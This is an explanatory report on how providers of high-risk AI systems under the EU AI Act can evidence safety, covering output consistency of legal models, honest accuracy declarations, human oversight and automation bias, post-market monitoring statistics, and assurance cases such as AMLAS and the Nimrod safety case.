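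Of the 24 questions on which all three models gave inconsistent answers, two concerned social security and one immigration. The table probably understates the problem, because a model that changes its answer in 2% of runs has a 67% chance of giving the same one 20 times in a row. However, these were unusually hard cases, and all three models are obsolete. GPT-5 never changed its answer within any version of the car accident case, though that case may also have been easier.

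Instability can affect which legal issues a system identifies, as well as the outcome. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes a system that splits Italian-language judgments into the legal issues they decide. In two runs with identical settings, the system identified the same issues in only 30 of 50 judgments. If a drafting tool were this inconsistent with an appellant's arguments, it might address an argument in one run and omit it in the next.

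### Consistency and entrenched error

The argument for consistency is that people in the same situation should get the same decision. An appellant should not win because the judge found her likeable, or lose because her file went to a stricter colleague. Consistent decisions also make the law easier to predict and courts more legitimate. On this view, a court should want software whose decisions, like GPT-5's, do not vary with irrelevant facts.

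But a system can be consistently wrong. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran also tested GPT-4.1, which gave the designers' answer in every run under the flexible standard and in no run under the fixed rule. Under the rule it made the same error every time, apparently because it chose the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the governing law required. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), which tests how models read contracts, also found that some consistent answers were the same mistake repeated. It recommends counting these separately from consistently correct answers.

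Suppose 1,000 people appeal against the loss of a disability benefit. Judges working alone decide 100 of the appeals wrongly, in various ways. When they follow a drafting tool, they decide only 50 wrongly, but all 50 concern people whose illness comes and goes, because the tool treats one good day as proof of recovery. People in that group now lose almost every time. When judges make different mistakes, lawyers and higher courts can see from the conflicting decisions that something needs attention. If every court uses the same tool, there may be no conflicting decisions to alert them.

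Legal realism, the view that judges do and sometimes should consider more than formal rules, also raises a deeper objection. Posner and Saran suggest that if judges' departures from the rules help the law develop and keep it acceptable to the public, a perfectly formal machine could endanger the rule of law. In their own experiment, for example, GPT-5 earned part of its perfect score by applying Kansas's cap on damages, as the materials instructed. The Kansas Supreme Court had struck down that cap as unconstitutional in 2019, after the judges had taken part but before GPT-5 did.

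This is a weaker argument for letting judges ignore rules than it may seem, because the Kansas court changed the law openly and gave reasons that others could criticise. A judge who quietly avoids the cap helps one claimant but leaves the next claimant's outcome to chance. Consistency is useful in a drafting tool only where the provider has separately shown that the consistent answer is legally sound. Judges must also be able to depart from that answer.

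### What a provider could honestly declare

In an example with invented figures, a company sells a tool that drafts reasons and proposes an outcome for disability benefit appeals. The company tests the tool on 400 recent appeals at one tribunal, all decided after the underlying model's training ended. Before seeing the drafts, lawyers list the points that the reasons in each case must address. They also check every citation in the drafts. Three experienced judges who had no part in the original decisions then decide each appeal independently.

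| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Citations that exist | 3,196 of 3,200 (99.9%) |
| Citations that exist, support the statement and are still valid law | 3,104 of 3,200 (97%) |
| Drafts without a wrong citation | 328 of 400 (82%) |
| Drafts that address every essential point | 364 of 400 (91%) |
| Same outcome as the judges, where all three agreed | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Same outcome in ten runs out of ten | 372 of 400 (93%) |

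The company could truthfully advertise 99.9%, but a judge who read that as the tool's accuracy would be badly misled, because nearly one draft in five contains a wrong citation. None of the six figures should be called "accuracy" on its own, so an honest declaration would give them all and explain in a sentence what each one measures.

The overall 95% does not show what is probably the most important number in the test, the error rate for people with good appeals. Of the 300 appeals on which the judges agreed, they would have allowed 100 and dismissed 200. The tool proposed the wrong outcome in 13 of the appeals they would have allowed and 2 of those they would have dismissed. A person with a clearly good appeal therefore has a 13% chance of an unfavourable draft, and because that figure comes from only 100 cases, the upper 95% confidence bound is about 20%.

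The judges split two to one on the remaining 100 appeals, and the tool's outcome matched the majority's in 60 of them. Adding these 60 to the 285 would give 86%, but it would treat a 2–1 vote as the correct answer. The company should instead report that its accuracy figure for outcomes excludes a quarter of the cases, and state how often the judges considered the draft's reasoning defensible in those cases. It could also make the tool present arguments for both sides whenever repeated runs give different results.

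The instructions for use would have to state that all these figures apply only to this tribunal, this benefit, this version of the tool and the law on the date of the test. If parliament changes the disability criteria, the old results no longer support the declaration. Under internal control, the company itself would judge whether this evidence is adequate, so publishing the method matters more than it would for a medical device. The figures also cover only the drafts, not whether judges notice the bad ones.

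The company could declare less about asylum appeals. Their outcomes depend heavily on whether the judge believes the applicant and on conditions in the country of origin, which can change within weeks. A draft may correctly cite an official report that a coup has just made outdated, so the declaration should state the date of the newest country information. If three judges agreed on only 150 of 400 asylum appeals, the company would have a meaningful accuracy figure for outcomes in well under half of such cases. Later events would seldom show whether the other decisions were right, because courts rarely learn what happened to the people they sent back.

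## Can human oversight and monitoring make up for what tests miss?

Nearly one in five drafts from the disability benefit tool contained a wrong citation, and the harm these errors do depends on whether judges notice them. EU law similarly relies on people to catch errors in every high-risk system. It also requires providers to keep collecting evidence after release.

### What Article 14 requires

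Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, notice malfunctions, override it and stop it safely. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

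Article 14(2) directs human oversight particularly at risks that persist despite the other requirements. A provider therefore can't excuse poor accuracy by saying that a nurse makes the final decision. The Act sets a concrete oversight rule only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may be exempt from this rule in some cases.

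Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council weakened the more general duty to train staff in Article 4. Organisations must now support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any particular level.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. Providers must enable awareness of over-reliance, but much depends on the deployer, such as how much time a nurse has for each patient. They also question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk of over-reliance directly.

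### Measuring the person and the system together

A written procedure can show that a nurse is allowed to override a triage tool, but not that she does so when the tool is wrong. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that traditional compliance tests do not easily fit human oversight requirements. The most convincing evidence is a measurement of how well people and the system perform together.

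In the earlier example, the triage tool missed 3% of critically ill patients, and nurses working alone missed 8%. Suppose nurses who use the tool spot 60% of the patients it misses, which sounds like good oversight. If they also dismiss 2% of its correct flags, nurses and tool together miss

0.03 × 0.4 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 3.1%

This is slightly more than the tool misses on its own. If the nurses dismiss only 0.5% of the correct flags, the combined rate falls to 1.7%. The provider therefore has to measure both how often staff correct the tool's errors and how often they override it when it is right.

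The tool's 12 missed patients are too few for this. The provider could collect 100 such cases and mix them with many ordinary ones, so that nurses don't start to expect mistakes. It could then randomly assign nurses to work with or without the tool.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some suggestions were deliberately wrong.

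| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating after a correct suggestion | Correct rating after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The scale has several neighbouring categories, so not every wrong rating would have harmed a patient.

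Explaining an AI model's advice may not help clinicians notice when the model is biased. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over biased advice alone could be due to chance.

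Training in AI did not prevent over-reliance in a small trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025). All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training. Those who received correct advice from a language model on six cases averaged 85%, and those whose advice contained errors in three of the six averaged 73%. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the training may have helped somewhat, but a provider can't treat training as proof that staff will catch errors.

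### Loan officers and judges with risk scores

The European Commission's research service tested oversight on 1,400 banking and personnel professionals in Italy and Germany. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) report that participants were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. This is a serious problem for lenders that rely on loan officers to correct a biased model. An officer who sees one applicant at a time is unlikely to notice that a model treats women worse on average.

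A risk score can also change how much weight people give to risk. In Green and Chen's (2021) study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Distort Human Decision-Making in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, 2,140 members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and government loans. In the loan task, the risk score made people more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they granted by 8.3%. Professional loan officers might react less strongly.

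In one real court, the judge's freedom to disagree with a risk assessment tool was valuable, although the tool itself added little. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined in about 1,900 cases whether the judge saw the tool's assessment before deciding on bail. Seeing it did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, but following its recommendations automatically would have given worse results than leaving the decision to the judge.

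### Losing the skill to take over

Oversight also assumes that staff can still do the work without the system. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined this at four Polish clinics that had introduced software to point out possible growths in the bowel. Doctors there still did some examinations without it, and the researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

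The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may also have changed between the two periods. The clinics did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than in the first period, when they worked without it. Lost skill alone would not easily explain that, since the software was there to help.

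Still, the result is worrying for any provider whose backup plan is to hand cases to a person. A hospital can schedule regular sessions without the software and record how well doctors perform. Otherwise it may discover the problem during a computer failure.

### Can oversight make a weak system look safe?

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies can make faulty systems easier to justify and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who approved the output. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the plan.

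Some forms of human oversight do improve results. In the German breast screening study, radiologists first judged each mammogram without a warning from the software. If they considered it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, the software prompted them to look again. These second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in mammograms that the software had labelled normal, so each caught some cancers the other had missed.

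A system can also be useful if it decides only the cases it handles well. *Combining the Strengths of Radiologists and AI for Breast Cancer Screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) used old mammograms to simulate software that decided the clear cases and left the doubtful ones to a radiologist. The software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but in one set-up the combination raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0, while the software decided 63% of cases. The simulation could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew that every case they saw was doubtful.

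Such successes are not typical. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. As AI improves, a human check could therefore make results worse more often, unless it is designed around the cases where people still do better.

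Green's objection is strong against oversight that exists only on paper, but much weaker against a particular arrangement that has passed a trial. Green himself asks for something close to such a trial. Authorities could apply the same standard by interpreting "effectively" in Article 14 as requiring measured results. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, already has a guideline on Article 14, and the 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on deployers' duties.

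### Monitoring and incident reports

Once the system is on the market, the provider must follow a post-market monitoring plan. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 72*, it must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life to check that the system still meets the requirements. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Medical device manufacturers and regulated banks can integrate this into the monitoring they already do.

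The Commission has to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties begin for lending and the courts. The template was going to be binding, but the European Parliament and Council made it voluntary so that providers could adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility may also make plans harder to compare.

Most of the useful data belong to deployers. Article 26 requires them to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and, if they control the input data, make sure the data suit the system's intended purpose. If a deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority. The Act doesn't clearly require a hospital to find out what happened to every patient and tell the provider, so the provider should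 arrange by contract to get outcome data.

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if the system contributed only indirectly. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. For medical devices, providers report harm to health under device law, and the AI Act requires them to report only breaches of fundamental rights obligations.

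In September 2025, the Commission published draft guidance and a reporting form for serious AI incidents (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It took comments until 7 November, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025).

Incident reports, like inspections, work best for harm that people notice. A discriminatory credit model produces thousands of refusals that each look ordinary, and only a comparison across many applicants would reveal the discrimination.

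The 2026 amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains these duties (Articles 72 and 73), and Digital Policy Alert treats them as applying to AI in regulated products since August 2026. But they probably have no practical effect yet, because the rules that make a system high-risk have not started to apply.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 also requires some deployers to predict how their own use of a system could harm people's rights. This duty applies to public bodies and private providers of public services for most Annex III uses, and to deployers that assess creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. It covers a court with a drafting tool and a bank with a credit model, but not a hospital whose scan-reading software is high-risk only as a medical device.

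Before first use, the deployer has to describe how, how often and on whom it will use the system, what harm could result, who will oversee it, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. Since the 2026 amendment, it can refer to relevant parts of an existing data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

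The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has called for clear and consistent guidance on fundamental rights impact assessments and contributed to the draft template that the Commission published on 16 November 2026. Comments are open until 15 January 2027, according to *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (European Commission, 2026). Unlike the template for monitoring plans, this one will be mandatory for deployers once it is final.

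A completed questionnaire is a forecast, so it is weak evidence that nobody's rights will suffer. It is more useful if it includes something the deployer can check later. For example, a bank might write that approval rates for men and women with equal incomes and debts should differ by no more than 2 percentage points, and name the person who will calculate the difference every quarter.

### How long a rise in errors can go unnoticed

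Suppose a system's error rate rises from 2% to 3% after release. The provider wants a test with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of cases it needs is approximately

*n* = (1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,400

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 5% and 80% on the normal curve. In 1,400 cases, the provider would expect 28 errors at the old rate and 42 at the new rate, and it would raise an alarm at about 37.

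Someone must have established the right answer in each of these cases. If a hospital checks 500 a month, the test takes nearly three months and still misses the rise one time in five. For a group that makes up a tenth of the cases, the same test takes more than two years. A lender that has to wait a year to see who defaults would need about 15 months.

A provider that checks the figures every month to catch a rise sooner, using a separate 5% test each time, has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids fixed periods by keeping a running score. In this example, each error adds ln(0.03/0.02), or about 0.41, and each correct result subtracts about 0.01, but the score never falls below zero. It tends to drift down at an error rate of 2% and rise at 3%. If the provider investigates whenever the score reaches 3, it will notice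 the rise after about 1,000 checked cases on average, or two months, and have a false alarm about once every 10,000 cases.

No statistical method helps if the checks are unreliable. A provider can count how often staff override the system immediately, but if staff accept wrong advice, the override rate can stay low while errors increase. It is safer to have someone judge a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer.

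Providers can also watch for early signs of trouble, such as missing readings or a sudden change in the share of patients the system flags. These checks can reveal a broken data connection within hours. But like the population stability index in lending, they can miss a change that leaves the inputs and scores looking normal.

### When an update needs a new assessment

If monitoring reveals a problem, the provider will want to change the system, and the change may make part of the provider's evidence obsolete. The provider needs a new conformity assessment only for a substantial modification, meaning an unplanned change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. The Act has no list of examples, but this definition suggests the following answers about changes to the triage tool.

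| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| A security fix that leaves all outputs the same | No |
| Yearly retraining, with methods and limits described in the original assessment | No |
| An unplanned switch to a different underlying model | Probably, because the old test results no longer describe the system |
| Extending the tool from adults to children | Yes, because the intended purpose changes |

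The hardest cases are unplanned updates that seem to improve the system. A model that is better on average may be worse for patients over 75, and the provider won't know until it has repeated the tests. The provider could argue that higher accuracy can't affect compliance, but it needs most of the same evidence whether or not that argument is legally correct.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed procedure for planned changes. Congress gave it the power to approve "predetermined change control plans" in 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make and the methods it will use to develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without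 a new application.

The AI Act allows much the same result but describes the plan in far less detail. The provider must document the planned changes and the technical means of keeping the system compliant. Under internal control, the provider approves its own plan, so a vague promise to "improve the model regularly" might go unchallenged until an inspection.

A good plan for the triage tool would state that the company retrains it once a year, with the same kinds of input and only for adults. The company would test each new version on new patients from several hospitals and replace the old version only if the new one met the original limits. It should also compare each version with the one it first assessed. If it compares each update only with the previous version and accepts a loss of half a percentage point in sensitivity each time, six updates could lower sensitivity from 97% to 94%,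 below the original limit of 95%.

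## How can separate pieces of evidence be joined into one case for safety?

The triage company has a risk file, several test reports, a trial with nurses and a monitoring plan, perhaps from four different teams. Each document may be sound, but someone still has to judge whether together they show that the tool is safe enough. An assurance case sets out this judgement as a structured argument. It divides a top claim about a system in a stated use into sub-claims, and links each sub-claim to its supporting evidence and assumptions. If the top claim is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case.

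The AI Act does not require an assurance case by name. Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain, and *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* breaks the legal requirements into separate checks, which help a provider notice missing tests. But Article 9(5) requires the system's overall residual risk to be acceptable, and a provider can hardly show that without explaining how its separate results combine.

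### Where safety cases come from

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins trace the use of safety cases to the nuclear industry of the 1950s. The practice spread after a British committee concluded in the 1970s that prescribing particular safety measures had not made workplaces safe. Graydon and Holloway (2016) explain in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that prescriptive rules encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date by the time they took effect. Britain therefore made operators assess their own risks and justify their own measures. Safety cases are now common in offshore oil, railways and defence, and some makers of cars and medical devices use them. The AI Act also sets goals and leaves most of the methods to the provider, so an assurance case suits it well.

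The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim, which a folder of test reports alone does not do. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several kinds of argument, including comparison with an existing system and compliance with a recognised standard. For example, a bank might argue that its model is acceptable because it makes fewer mistakes than the loan officers it assists, but the bank would then have to show that the comparison was fair.

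### AMLAS, step by step

The best-known method for machine learning comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. One of their examples is a component that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car.

1. **Scope.** The developer decides which of the car's safety requirements the component has to meet. When the car is 50 metres from a crossing, for instance, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it.
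2. **Requirements.** The developer turns this into something measurable, such as locating each person to within 5 pixels, in any pose and in all expected lighting. Experts or simulations then check that a component which meets these numbers would make the car safe enough.
3. **Data.** The developer specifies what the data must contain, such as images from the height of the car's camera at all times of day. It then collects three separate sets, for development, internal testing and final verification.
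4. **Learning.** The developer trains several models, compares them on the internal test set and chooses one. A log records the reasons for each important decision.
5. **Verification.** People who are sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the third data set, which the developers have never seen. They can also use formal verification.
6. **Deployment.** The developer installs the model in the car, tests the whole system in realistic situations and monitors the assumptions. If the model is meant only for daylight, the car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets dark.

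Each stage ends with a template for one part of the argument, which the developer fills in with its own evidence. If a later stage reveals a problem, the developer goes back to an earlier one. AMLAS calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) illustrates the work involved by applying the whole method to an emergency braking system for pedestrians.

AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and assumes that the safety requirements for the whole system are correct. It is also designed mainly for models trained on labelled examples before release, which include most credit models and models that read medical scans, but not large language models.

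### General-purpose AI and the BIG argument

In 2025, the University of York's *The BIG Argument* proposed a broader approach, which it presents as suitable for general-purpose models too. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Under this approach, the case should consider safety together with other concerns such as privacy and fairness, combine technical evidence with evidence about people and organisations, and build on established safety practice for the setting.

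The setting is the hard part to specify for a general-purpose model, because its maker does not know all the ways others will use it. In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) note that such models already power conversational assistants in clinics. They also note that the way companies develop these models can be too complex for existing assurance methods, which assume a specific context.

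Some makers of the most advanced models have adopted safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise much of this work for arguing that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers reduced its dangers throughout its design, and that testing it by firing birds at it is only one step in the argument. They want the safety case to begin during development and continue until the system is retired. They also criticise one published case for claiming that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack without an argument connecting the evidence to that claim.

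A hospital software company that builds on a model it had no part in developing would have to treat the supplier's statements as assumptions in its safety case and rely more on tests of the finished product.

### A case for a credit-scoring system

Suppose a bank builds software that recommends whether to grant a personal loan, and a loan officer decides. The top claim is that when officers in the bank's branches use version 2 for loans of up to €20,000, the risk of unjustified refusals is acceptable. The bank has defined "acceptable" in advance to mean that applicants near the cutoff default about as often as the model predicts and that, when an applicant's credit record is missing, its absence changes at most 5% of final decisions.

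| Sub-claim | Evidence | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data represent the bank's applicants | Comparison of 60,000 past applications with last year's applicants, by age, income and region | Shares differ by at most 3 points | At most 2 points |
| The error rate is low where it matters | 1,000 randomly approved applicants near the cutoff, with a predicted default rate of 10% | Default rate between 8% and 12%, allowing for chance | 96 defaults (9.6%) |
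| The software is robust to missing records | Credit record deleted from 5,000 files, after which the software fills in average values | At most 12% of recommendations change | 500 (10%) |
| Officers correct the resulting mistakes | Trial with 40 officers and incomplete files, each with a warning on the screen | At least 60% corrected | 70% |

All four results are within their limits, so a checklist would end here. To reach the top claim, however, the bank also has to combine the last two results. Missing records change 10% of recommendations and officers correct 70% of those, so the share of final decisions affected is

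0.10 × (1 − 0.70) = 3%

This is below the 5% limit, but the calculation works only if officers see a warning on every incomplete file. The bank therefore has to record this assumption and look for evidence that it is true.

It turns out to be false. The trial used an earlier version of the software, which showed a warning whenever a field was empty. Version 2 fills empty fields with average values before the file reaches the officer, so the warning never appears. If officers without a warning correct only a tenth of the changed recommendations, 9% of decisions are affected and the top claim fails. The people affected would often be young or newly arrived from abroad, since they are the least likely to have a credit record.

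The bank can fix this by showing the warning even when the software has filled in the values, then repeating the trial with the new version. A trial of version 2 with real officers could also have revealed the problem. The argument can reveal it earlier and more cheaply, but only if someone writes down the step that connects the two results.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had leaked and ignited on an exposed hot pipe (Haddon-Cave, 2017, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*). The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before.

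The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), he condemned the safety case. It had taken almost four years and cost over £400,000, yet it "missed the key dangers", according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of those involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed.

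*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) connects this failure with the criticisms of Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer who has written several papers against the approach. One of her main objections is confirmation bias. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. A bank could easily make the same mistake with a credit model it has used for ten years, especially if the alternative is delaying a product. Feakins and colleagues cite a similar objection from the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases.

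### Putting a number on confidence

Even an honest safety case can leave it unclear how confident anyone should be in its top claim. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA, examined 12 proposed methods for calculating that confidence. They found that nine gave implausible answers in some examples, and that only two of the 12 came with any empirical assessment. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service.

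Averaging the confidence in each sub-claim can overstate the confidence in the top claim. Suppose the bank is 99% confident in each of the first three sub-claims but only 10% confident in the one about loan officers. The average is 77%, but if the top claim requires all four to be true, its probability cannot be higher than 10%.

A safer calculation, from elementary probability, adds up the doubts about the sub-claims. If the top claim is true whenever all four sub-claims are, and each sub-claim is 95% likely, the chance that at least one sub-claim is false is at most 4 × 5% = 20%. The top claim is then at least 80% likely, whether or not the sub-claims depend on each other. With 20 sub-claims at 95%, the doubts add up to 100%, so the calculation no longer guarantees any minimum probability above zero for the top claim.

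The result is no more reliable than its inputs, many of which are expert opinions. It also covers only the doubts that someone has thought of. Before the bank noticed the missing warning, it might have put all four sub-claims at 95% and calculated a reassuring figure for a top claim that was false. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding the weakest part of a case than for deciding whether to approve a system.

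### Counter-arguments, reviewers and updates

One way supporters of assurance cases answer the charge of bias is to include counter-arguments in the case itself. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. In an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the evidence is a test of an emergency protocol, and the defeater is evidence that people would not follow it under pressure. The test result counts for less if the defeater is strong.

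A reviewer of the bank's case could object that the 5,000 people in the robustness test all had a credit record, which the bank deleted. People who have never had a record may differ from them. The bank would then have to test the software on real applicants without records, or narrow the top claim to exclude them.

This only works if people look for defeaters. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) searched 20 years of publications for them and often found partial assurance cases that mentioned none. It sorted those it did find into seven broad categories, which reviewers could use as prompts.

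Independent review is another safeguard, but it was not enough for the Nimrod, whose safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. A reviewer needs enough time, access to the evidence and no reason to fear giving bad news. A bank that assesses its own model could at least ask staff who did not build it to write the strongest case against the top claim, because that is harder to do carelessly than approving a document.

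A case can also change as new data arrive. Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023), in *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, explain that a traditional case is static. Its writers establish enough confidence for the system to be approved, and having to change the argument later suggests that it was invalid from the start. A dynamic case uses measurements from operation to update the argument. The bank could measure each month what share of incomplete files carried a warning. If the share fell below 100%, the bank would know that its assumption no longer held and which claim depended on it.

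The AI Act requires monitoring, but *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) points out that it does not specify how confident a provider must be in a claim or how long the claim remains valid. The paper proposes giving each claim a confidence level and an expiry date. It would also treat any change to the system's configuration as a substantial modification, which is much stricter than the Act. An assurance case allows a more moderate approach, because it shows which claims an update affects. If the bank changes its credit agency, for instance, it has to repeat the tests that used the agency's records but probably not the comparison of applicants' ages.

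### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Nobody has shown convincingly that safety cases work. Habli and colleagues, who support the approach, say the empirical evidence for its value is weak. The main review they found relies on published literature and interviews with practitioners, and they describe reports from large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". One rival theory is that companies would do better to spend the money on following detailed standards for their industry.

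Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying the safety of aircraft software: a safety case, a detailed list of hazards and the documents that an aviation standard already requires. Researchers would examine whether each improved engineers' understanding of how the software could contribute to accidents, then count safety incidents over five years. Such a study would be expensive, and few companies would do the same safety work twice. Habli and colleagues expect a rigorous argument to make little difference for familiar software, such as that in a conventional braking system, but more for new software, such as a system that taxis an aircraft autonomously. If they are right, a bank would gain less from an assurance case for a simple scoring formula than from one for a language model that reads applicants' bank statements.

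No published experiment appears to have tested whether assessors make better decisions with an assurance case than with the same evidence alone. Such an experiment would be much cheaper than a five-year study. Researchers could give assessors the file for a credit model, include the argument at random, and plant a fault like the missing warning in half of the files. They could then count the faults each group found and the sound systems it rejected. The second count matters because an argument could make assessors more suspicious without making them more accurate. The experiment should also include badly written cases, since a polished argument for an unsafe system might persuade assessors to approve it.
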